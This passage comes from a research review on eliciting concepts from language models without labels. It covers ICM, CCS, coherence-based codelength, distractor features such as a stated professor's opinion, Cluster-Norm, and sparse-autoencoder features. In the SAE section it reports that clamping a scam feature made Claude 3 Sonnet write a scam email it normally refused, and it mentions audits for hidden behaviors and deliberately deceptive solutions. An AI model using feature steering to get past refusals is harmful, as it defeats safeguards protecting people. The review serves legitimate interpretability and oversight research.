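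Bootstrapping with consistency rules recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and prompting with many golden labels. Fine-tuning the model on the resulting labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on golden labels. Bootstrapping also took much less compute than ICM, which has to recheck every existing label at each step, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70B model took ICM hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

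If several quite different searches reach the same labels, that mostly helps in measuring salience, because the result probably reflects the model and the data more than the details of one algorithm. Bootstrapping also tends to increase mutual predictability without calculating it, because the model assigns each new label taking earlier ones into account.

TruthfulQA has a more serious problem. Its consistency rule used the golden labels, requiring two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their golden labels matched and opposite labels if they differed. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg share a golden label, so the method must label all four true or all four false. Only one city can be the biggest, so "all false" is the obvious choice even without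 much information about Europe. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA was therefore not obtained entirely without labels. The leak is unlikely to explain all of it, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would require golden labels to locate it. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties.

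Other attempts to use ICM have succeeded. One of Wen's co-authors reproduced the original findings with separate code and a different base model, and Mahbub and colleagues got ICM to work on new datasets. They ran each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labelling, which may have protected them from runs that collapsed. Because a run can collapse, a single failed run of ICM is weak evidence that a concept is not salient.

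The results also depend on the size of the training set. When it grew to about 30,000 examples, training on golden labels improved performance by 10 points, while the simple label-free methods gained less and mostly did not improve at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Matching golden labels on a small set means only that the method recovered what the model had already learned, which may be less than the model could learn.

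### Coherence as a codelength

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a labelling as

χ = sum over labels of log₂ P(this label | the labels before it)

Coherence is the negative of the codelength from earlier sections, with the language model as the predictor. A labelling with a coherence of −100 takes 100 bits to transmit. Searching for the most coherent labels therefore means searching for those with the shortest codelength.

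Coherence is also the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole labelling in advance, so it is a direct version of EleutherAI's idea that salience works like a prior probability. On this account, a concept is salient if the model assigns its labels a high probability as a set.

ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because it measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Suppose a model labels a pair of opposite statements False–True with probability 0.9 and True–False with probability 0.1. The codelengths are 0.15 and 3.3 bits, so coherence favors the first labelling. But given either label, the model predicts the other with probability 1. Mutual predictability is therefore zero, its highest possible value, for both labellings and cannot separate them. Coherence takes account of how plausible the labels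 were to begin with, which is closer to what salience should mean.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a short codelength limits overfitting. Suppose a researcher has golden labels for N randomly chosen examples. With probability 1 − δ, a labelling's accuracy on those examples differs from its accuracy on the whole set by at most

√[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where B is its codelength in bits. With 1,000 golden labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 11 percentage points for a labelling of 10 bits and 32 points for one of 100 bits. A second theorem concerns which model to use for measuring the codelength. The guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generated the correct labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation.

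The theorems rest on assumptions that matter here:

- The order of the labels must not affect the total codelength. Language models satisfy this only approximately, because they are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt.
- The first theorem needs some golden labels. With N = 0 it guarantees nothing.
- The second theorem covers worst-case outcomes with very small δ, and concerns a lower limit on accuracy. Another method could still do better on typical problems.

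Without labels, Qiu and colleagues treat pretraining as a form of supervision, since the model has already learned from a vast amount of mostly sensible text. They conjecture, but have not proved, that maximizing coherence under such a model can match supervised training with a complexity penalty. The theory therefore gives a reason to favor labels with a short codelength when the model's expectations are good. It does not guarantee that the most coherent labels are correct, since a widespread false belief could also have a short codelength.

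Their experiments also show that accuracy can fall if a search runs too long. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answer 100 mathematics problems and repeatedly revise each answer in light of the others. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a researcher without golden labels could not have known when to stop. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, so the team had the model generate about half its answers without seeing the revised ones.

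### Which number measures salience

The accuracy of the recovered labels is the most obvious measure of salience, but it also depends on how hard the task is. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to several kinds of moral judgement. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 86% on everyday moral questions and 60% on utilitarian ones, which required choosing the more pleasant of two situations. This gap may reflect the small model's limited ability rather than a difference in salience, since the 70B model scored 76% on the utilitarian questions with a zero-shot prompt and 82% with ICM. If the 8B model was unable to answer those questions, golden labels would not have helped it much either.

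A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement over guessing:

recovery = (label-free accuracy − 50%) / (golden-label accuracy − 50%)

For ICM this gives 0.96 on GSM8K, 0.97 on TruthfulQA and 0.97 on author gender, so the three concepts seem about equally salient. For CCS it gives 0.60 on GSM8K and 0.31 on TruthfulQA, so mathematical correctness seems far more salient than truth. Model size differed between the two tasks, and TruthfulQA had the leak, but the contrast between ICM and CCS is large enough to show that recovery depends on the method as well as the concept. Recovery also depends on the training set. If golden labels raised accuracy on GSM8K by another 10 points, ICM's recovery would drop from 0.96 to about 0.71, even though ICM had found the same labels.

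Researchers still need to compare the recovered labels with golden labels, even when the score U is high and the labels are coherent. A high score shows that the labels follow some concept, but not which one. In the poem test, ICM could have found highly predictable labels based on rhyme or imagery.

A more informative measure would compare the codelength of the golden labels with that of the labels the search returned, using the same model, texts and prompt. If the returned labels have the shorter codelength, another concept is more salient in the model than the desired one. If the golden labels do, the search failed to find them, and a better search might succeed. The difference in bits would measure how much more or less salient the desired concept is than the one returned. This comparison requires golden labels, so it can be used to study salience on known tasks but not to check the result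 on an unknown one.

Such a comparison should also correct for labels that are likely on their own. If a model tends to answer "True" to everything, a set of mostly True labels has a short codelength whatever the concept. It could help to subtract the log-probability of each answer on its own from the coherence of the whole set, as Qiu and colleagues do. They tested this correction on solutions to hard math problems, some of which GPT-5 had written to be convincing but wrong. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them separately. After the correction, the honest solutions scored higher because they made one another more predictable.

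The researcher should also run the search both with and without the concept's name in the prompt. If the labels match the concept only when the prompt names it, the result mainly reflects the effect of naming it. A concept that the search finds without its name is salient in a stronger sense, which matters more when weak labels are the only indication of the task.

### What success on easy datasets shows

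The high scores may partly reflect memorization, since Llama's pretraining data may have included the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues point out that zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing and that they had changed the format of the questions. They also trained an assistant with ICM on data that the base model had not seen. This evidence makes memorization less likely to fully explain the scores, though a model could still recall an answer once a few examples have made the format clear.

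A more basic problem is that the standard datasets favor these methods. Canavan and colleagues identify three properties that help: no other feature is more salient to the model than truth, correct and incorrect examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Success on such data shows that the concept can be more salient than the other features present, which may not be very salient themselves.

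The balance between correct and incorrect examples is easy to overlook because nobody knows it in advance without labels. Canavan and colleagues tested its effect with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 AUROC at separating malicious commands from safe ones. Yet the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, clearly had relevant information, because a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with it.

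When every mathematics solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and the principal-component method did at least as well as on balanced data, but they did significantly worse when every solution was right. The model and the concept were the same in both cases, so a label-free score can depend substantially on which examples the researcher collects.

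## Which concept wins when several fit the data

A label-free method picks out one concept from the many that fit the data, so a researcher can use it to test which of two concepts is more salient. The researcher builds data in which the two concepts give different labels, runs a method that could follow either, and checks which concept the resulting labels match.

Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning suit a contest in which the concepts agree on every training example and disagree on every test example, as with the toxic and explicit comments in the first section. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran contests of this kind in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their score for a concept h is

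h-accuracy = (test examples where the method's label matches h) / (all test examples)

The two concepts' scores always add up to 1, and 0.5 for each means that the method has no overall preference.

When a method uses no training labels, the researcher instead makes the two concepts unrelated across the data. Suppose 1,000 political statements are split equally into true left-wing, false left-wing, true right-wing and false right-wing ones. A method that sorts them perfectly by political side matches the political labels 100% of the time and the truth labels 50% of the time. If the researcher reported only the 50% figure, the method would seem to have found nothing.

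Training a model to follow instructions can change which concept it uses when several fit the data. Si and colleagues gave 16 examples that fit two concepts to the base GPT-3 model and to a version trained to follow instructions. The examples were labelled 0 or 1, so the labels did not name either concept. Both models had a strong tendency to sort reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length. On tasks about pairs of texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use shallow features like shared words, while the instruction-trained model used the intended concept.

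Naming the intended concept in an instruction hardly changed the base model's accuracy on that concept. On average, accuracy rose by 1.6 points when the instruction named the dataset's usual concept and fell by 2.4 points when it named the alternative. The other version's accuracy rose by 12.2 and 24.2 points, respectively. Replacing half the examples with ones that only the intended concept could explain helped the base model more than the instruction did, raising its accuracy by 12.9 and 18.6 points.

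### Arbitrary features can satisfy CCS

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google, 2023) examines which concept label-free elicitation methods find when several fit the data. It starts with a proof about CCS, whose loss rewards confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would meet this condition.

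The proof takes any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it begins with "What". Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. Now consider a probe that gives the "Yes" version the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's answers depend only on the first word of the question. A second theorem extends the result to probes that give intermediate probabilities. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair, replacing them with 0.1 and 0.9 reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. Someone could reverse any selection of answers in this way and produce any labelling. (This theorem uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

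The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. CCS could still find truth in practice, though this would depend on which features stand out in the activations rather than on its loss function. Experiments are needed to determine which features do.

### Inserted words and stated opinions

The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Label-free methods identified the reviews' sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. The principal-component method and a simple clustering method sorted the reviews by the inserted word instead. CCS's results varied between runs that differed only in their starting weights, and many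 runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

This result is puzzling because both versions in a contrast pair end with the same word. A direction that represented only "Banana" would give both versions the same score, which the CCS loss penalizes. In the comments on Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' post about the project, a team member suggested that the model also represents a combination of the answer and the inserted word. If a direction gives high scores to "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" and low scores to the other two combinations, the two versions in each pair get opposite scores, and the inserted word determines which is higher. Subtracting the average "positive" activation does not remove this direction, because the "Banana" and "Shed" examples cancel out in the average. A reader doubted that language models generally represent such combinations. The team member replied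 that unpublished plots supported the explanation in these experiments and that anything more general was speculation.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen view of the review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. One statement of her view was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions.

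In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate.

In T5-11B, a concept can also be present but not salient in the competition sense. On a task about the topics of texts, every label-free method scored close to chance, yet a linear classifier trained on golden labels could solve it.

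Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing label-free methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. They expect better methods to have the same problem because a language model has to represent what many different people believe. Each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding consistency rules may not single out the truth. In their post, they estimate a more than 95% chance that CCS will not directly help with alignment, and a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general will not.

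They also tried to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political position, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was probably right. A reader objected that a base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text, so it has no knowledge of its own for a method to find. On that view, when truth competes with Alice's opinion, both are imitated points of view.

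### Normalizing within clusters

If a distracting feature misleads the search, removing it beforehand should help. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They define a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot, so a researcher can measure salience without testing which of several concepts the search finds.

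Their method averages the two activations in each contrast pair, groups similar averages into clusters, and normalizes the "positive" and "negative" versions separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" version has a high score on the combined direction described above, so subtracting their average removes this shared score. The difference between true and false versions should remain, because averaging a pair hides which version is true, so the clusters do not form around truth.

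The table gives average accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, using Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster-Norm | Classifier trained on golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

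Cluster-Norm recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion even with ordinary normalization, although accuracy on sentiment was still low. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models. Whether probes follow a character's opinion instead of the truth therefore depends on the model.

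Cluster-Norm cannot help when the prompt changes how salient truth itself is. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful professor. Adding Cluster-Norm left these scores almost unchanged, at 0.65 and 0.76.

Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on mathematics problems where the prompt reported a professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. This may be because the inserted words and Alice's opinion took only two values, which form neat clusters, while the professor gave a different number for every problem.

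### Professors, politics and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues wanted competing features that could plausibly occur in real use, such as flattery of the user's beliefs and political bias. They ran all of these contests on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. For GSM8K, each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then attached one of three cues to a randomly chosen solution:

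- Sycophancy: the prompt said "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer.
- Punctuation: the solution contained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- Tense: the solution was in the past or future tense.

The other two contests, mentioned in earlier sections, used existing labels and no inserted cues. The political statements come from the LIAR dataset, and the toxic and explicit comments come from the Civil Comments dataset.

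| Data | Concept the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result for most methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Professor's answer | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Labels matched political leaning better |
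| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better |

When the prompt for LIAR asked about political leaning instead, every method's labels still matched political leaning better than correctness. This fits the GPT-3 results, where instructions had little effect on the base model.

Each of the last two contests had one exception. On LIAR, ensembles built from principal components matched correctness better than they matched political leaning. On Civil Comments, bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's own labels become the examples for the next round, produced labels that matched sexual explicitness, as requested. Neither method succeeded in both contests, so a researcher who did not know the competing feature could not have known which method to use.

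One of two ideas for improving label-free methods is that if the most prominent direction represents the wrong concept, another may represent the right one. Canavan and colleagues tested this idea with ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or principal components. In one version, they gave each new direction a positive or negative vote so that it agreed with the existing ensemble on most examples. In the other, they gave more weight to directions that could be used to identify the larger of two numbers, a task for which correct labels are easy to obtain.

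The second idea was to train on those easy labels directly. One probe learned only from the number comparisons, and another minimized a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and its error on the comparisons. Both still tracked political leaning on LIAR. The comparisons contain nothing about politics, so their correct labels did not stop the probes from picking up a competing feature in a new task. The ensembles and combinations sometimes outperformed older methods, but none did so reliably.

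A competing feature can also be unplanned. In their project summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that label-free methods did badly at detecting malicious computer commands even on balanced data. They attribute this partly to features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting them by length would have revealed almost nothing about which were dangerous.

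The experiments show which concept the prompts and probes follow in one fairly small model. They did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so a student trained on weak labels might follow a different concept.

### Other reasons a concept might win

Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy reduced accuracy the most because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. However, the size of the effect also depends on how strong the experimenter makes the cue. T5-FLAN-XXL followed Alice only after the prompt had repeated her view several times, so sentiment would have seemed more salient than her opinion with one mention, but less salient with five. There is no obvious way to match the strength of cues as different as exclamation marks and a mention of a professor. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of each cue and report how strong it must be for the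 model to follow it half the time.

To the model, the professor's answer is also evidence about which solution is correct, because nothing in the prompt reveals that the researchers chose it at random. A model that is unsure of the arithmetic might reasonably trust a professor, and it would then still be judging correctness, but from misleading information. The same applies to Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert, but not to extra exclamation marks, which carry no information about correctness. Farquhar and colleagues mention the even simpler possibility that their probes only detected whether Alice's word and the proposed answer were the same, without representing her opinion.

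Errors in the golden labels can exaggerate how badly a concept loses. If a fifth of the correctness labels in LIAR were wrong, a method that judged correctness perfectly would match only 80% of them. But label errors cannot explain a clear match with political leaning, which must come from the method. Correctness and political leaning are unrelated in this dataset, so a method that followed correctness alone would match about half of the political labels, however noisy the correctness labels were.

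Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation for LIAR. Judging a politician's claim often takes specific facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may lack, and a model can't follow a concept it can't apply. The claim's wording, however, may be enough to reveal its politics. The success of the principal-component ensembles suggests that Llama has some information about correctness, but it may not have enough for it to favor correctness over politics. *Learning Which Features Matter*, a 2020 study of how pretraining affects such preferences, guards against this problem by first checking that a model can learn each feature alone, then testing which feature it prefers only if it can learn both.

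Two concepts can both pass that check and still differ in difficulty, which may itself affect salience. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) examines small networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When new classifiers trained on the networks' activations could use either feature to predict the labels well, they relied much more on the easy one. Researchers should therefore distinguish a concept that the model cannot apply from one that it can apply but represents less prominently, since only the second is a matter of salience.

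### The circularity problem

Canavan and colleagues suggest that toxicity is more salient than sexual explicitness, but their only evidence is the result they use this to explain. If most methods had followed explicitness, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that explicitness is more salient. The results therefore cannot test the hypothesis, because no outcome would have counted against it.

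We can avoid part of this problem by using the results of some contests to predict others. If toxicity beats explicitness and explicitness beats insults, then toxicity should beat insults. If insults won, no single scale of salience could account for the three results. The contests between 37 properties in the first section suit this check better than a single pair does. But even a perfectly consistent ranking would only summarize what the methods do, without explaining it.

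An explanation needs a measurement that does not come from a contest. It would have to meet several conditions:

1. The researcher measures each concept before the contest, with a different procedure from the one that will compete.
2. The two concepts are unrelated in the data used for measuring. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows why this matters, because the measured availability of a misleading feature rose as its correlation with the correct label increased.
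3. The concepts have similar rates of label error and similar shares of positive examples, and the model can apply each one when it has no competitor.
4. The researcher records the expected winner in advance, for pairs of concepts that played no part in developing the measure.

Work outside pretrained language models has come closest to meeting these conditions. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) measured how well a probe could decode each feature from an untrained network. When two features both predicted the labels, the trained network relied more on the one that had been easier to decode before training, sometimes even when the other predicted the labels better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used artificial data to vary availability and predictivity separately, and found that networks could rely on a more available feature even when it was less predictive.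 *Sometimes less is more* also sets availability, through the number of bits a rule depends on.

Researchers can't set how available a natural concept such as toxicity is in Llama, so they have to measure it. One candidate measure is codelength, which a later section examines. Another is Schouten and Bloem's score for directions, which requires no labels. In their data about causes and effects, sentiment ranked above truth, but the second-ranked direction still identified the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. They recognized sentiment only by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, such as guests who "went hungry" and guests who "were gracious", so a comparison between two concepts chosen in advance could have missed it.

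If these scores predicted which concept wins under CCS, that would be only weak evidence that they measure salience, because CCS favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. Predicting which concept wins under prompting or fine-tuning would be a much harder test.

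## How prominent a concept is among sparse-autoencoder features

Schouten and Bloem used a score to rank directions in a model's activations without labels, but they had to read examples to recognize that the top direction tracked sentiment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels and yields thousands or millions of directions, many of which respond to something a person can describe. A researcher who matches one of these directions to a concept can measure how prominent that direction is among the rest, without setting up a contest between concepts.

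### How an SAE takes activations apart

A language model's activation at one layer has only a few thousand numbers, but the model seems to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm because any one passage involves only a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to recover the separate directions by learning a large dictionary of them and writing each activation as a sum of a few entries. SAE researchers use the word "feature" for an entry in this dictionary, not for a rule that labels text.

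Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized assistant model. Given the activation x at one token, the SAE computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and F is the number of features. Training chooses the directions, the weights wᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. The training loss, averaged over many tokens, is

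loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance. If an activation extends s units along a direction that only one feature covers, the loss is lowest when that feature's strength is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so such a feature would fire only if s were above 2.5. An SAE can therefore leave out a concept that takes up little of the activation, even if a linear probe could read it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features at each token.

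The team trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so measurements based on these features missed up to 35% of it.

### Matching a feature to a concept

SAE features come with index numbers but no descriptions. With labelled texts, a researcher can compare each feature's average activation on texts with and without the concept, and pick the feature with the largest difference. Without labels, the researcher can write a prompt about the concept, list the features that fire most strongly, and have another language model describe each one from the texts that activate it. The strongest features often track punctuation or particular words, so Templeton and colleagues looked for features that fired on several prompts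 about a concept but not on contrasting prompts.

One of their features shows how much checking it can take to match a feature to a concept. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code and on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. But it also fired on division by zero, and the team concluded that it represents a broad variety of coding errors. When they gave the model correct code and held the feature at a high value, the model produced an error message.

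Such tests are better at showing that the concept is present when the feature fires than that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how often a feature misses its concept. A feature that responds to only half the toxic comments, for example, will make toxicity look less prominent than it is.

Automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it and might have concluded that the dictionary had no such feature.

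### Five ways to measure prominence

After matching a feature to a concept, a researcher can measure its prominence in several ways:

- Frequency is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. It reflects how common the concept is in the chosen texts.
- Strength is the feature's average value when it fires. It reflects how much of the activation the concept takes up when it is present.
- Reconstruction share is how much the error rises when the researcher deletes the feature. It combines frequency and strength.
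- Dictionary size is the number of features in the smallest SAE that has one for the concept.
- Classification is how well the best feature, or the best few, can sort labelled examples by the concept. It is the only one of the five that always needs golden labels.

These measures can rank two concepts in opposite orders. Suppose an SAE has one feature for toxicity and one for sexual explicitness, and a researcher measures both on comments from a news site.

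| Measure (invented figures) | Toxicity | Sexual explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the feature fires | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average strength when it fires | 5 | 20 |
| Rise in average squared error without it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Smallest dictionary with such a feature | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Accuracy using this feature alone | 90% | 80% |

The third row assumes that each feature always fires at the same strength and that its direction does not overlap with anything else in the activation. Deleting a feature then adds the square of its strength to the error each time it would have fired. The average increase in error is 0.02 × 5² = 0.5 for toxicity and 0.005 × 20² = 2 for explicitness.

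For the last row, suppose half the comments have each property. The toxicity feature fires in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones. The explicitness feature fires in only 60% of explicit comments, perhaps the bluntest ones, and in no non-explicit comments. Toxicity is more prominent by frequency, dictionary size and classification, while explicitness is more prominent by strength and reconstruction share.

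None of the five captures whether the model uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", whose answer is Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero and recorded the change in the output. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effects but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten most influential. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a strong feature may contribute little to the answer.

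Researchers who rank features by strength also have to remove many of the top ones. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for uncovering hidden behaviors in models, takes the 50 strongest features at each token. It uses a language model to discard the merely syntactic ones, and drops tokens whose remaining features do not form a coherent group. The final list therefore depends on how the language model classifies features as well as on the activations.

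The classification measure depends on how many features the researcher combines. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this with restaurant and business reviews, among other data, by requiring several features to fire together. Each added feature can exclude reviews that have the concept as well as reviews that lack it. In very sparse SAEs, the score typically fell as the number of features grew. At intermediate sparsity it rose and then fell, and in denser SAEs it rose slowly. Comparing two concepts by their best single feature could therefore give a different result from comparing them by their best five.

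### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appears in text. Templeton and colleagues studied this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They gave the model a short prompt naming each concept and took the five most active features on the last token. A language model described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

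Common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually did not. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of working features. A feature counted as working if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The smallest dictionary had about 1 million working features, so its threshold was roughly one mention per million tokens. The largest had about 12 million, so its threshold was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The threshold was similar for all four kinds of concept.

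The dictionary size at which a concept gets its own feature may mostly measure how often people write about the concept, which makes it a questionable measure of salience. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Even the boroughs without features were therefore salient in the sense that the model could name them. A model can also represent a concept through a combination of broader features, such as "in New York state" and "large non-capital city" for New York City. The team could not tell whether the frequency that matters is in the model's training text or the SAE's, since the two were very similar.

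An SAE can miss a direction because it is rarely active, even if it is as strong as the others when active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. Some directions were active thousands of times as often as others, but all had similar strengths when active. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

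Among safety traits, for example, an SAE trained on ordinary web text may have many features for common insults and none for an unusual kind of deception. A researcher could reduce this imbalance by training the SAE on text in which the concepts being compared are equally common.

### Safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found features for many safety-related concepts, including security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, slurs, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons and scam emails. They found many of these features by writing prompts about the concept, so the list does not show how prominent the features are compared with others. The features also came from Sonnet, an assistant model rather than a base model, although the SAE's training text contained no conversations in the assistant format.

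Some of the features affected what the model did. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote one when the team held the scam feature at ten times its highest observed value. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, a general feature for harmful content contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the refusal. This is better evidence than the scam result that the model uses a feature, because the harmful-content feature was at its natural strength, while the scam feature was set to a strength the team never observed in ordinary text.

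The team warns against concluding much from the existence of these features. A prominent deception feature, for instance, could come from crime novels in the training text.

### SAE probes compared with ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few features should need fewer labels than one trained on thousands of raw activations, and wrong labels should affect it less. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on those features alone. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

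In most comparisons, the team tested whether adding SAE probes to ordinary probes improved the results, again using held-out examples to choose the best method.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
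| Wrong labels | Up to half flipped at random | No meaningful gain |
| Changed test texts | 8 datasets, for example with translated text | Often worse than ordinary probes |

In the tests with wrong labels and changed texts, they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe, because the held-out examples would have misled them about which was better.

A feature that identified the phrase "living room" illustrates the last row. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. It hardly responded to the phrase in other languages, so it represented some English words rather than the idea of a living room.

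One exception is a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 25% of its labels appear to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. A probe on a single SAE feature, a probe on 128 features and an ordinary probe were all trained on the original labels, and they were about equally accurate when scored against the corrected labels. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the 128-feature probe did considerably better than the ordinary probe, and the single-feature probe did better still. This is probably because an ordinary probe can learn some of the errors in the labels, which a single-feature probe can hardly fit.

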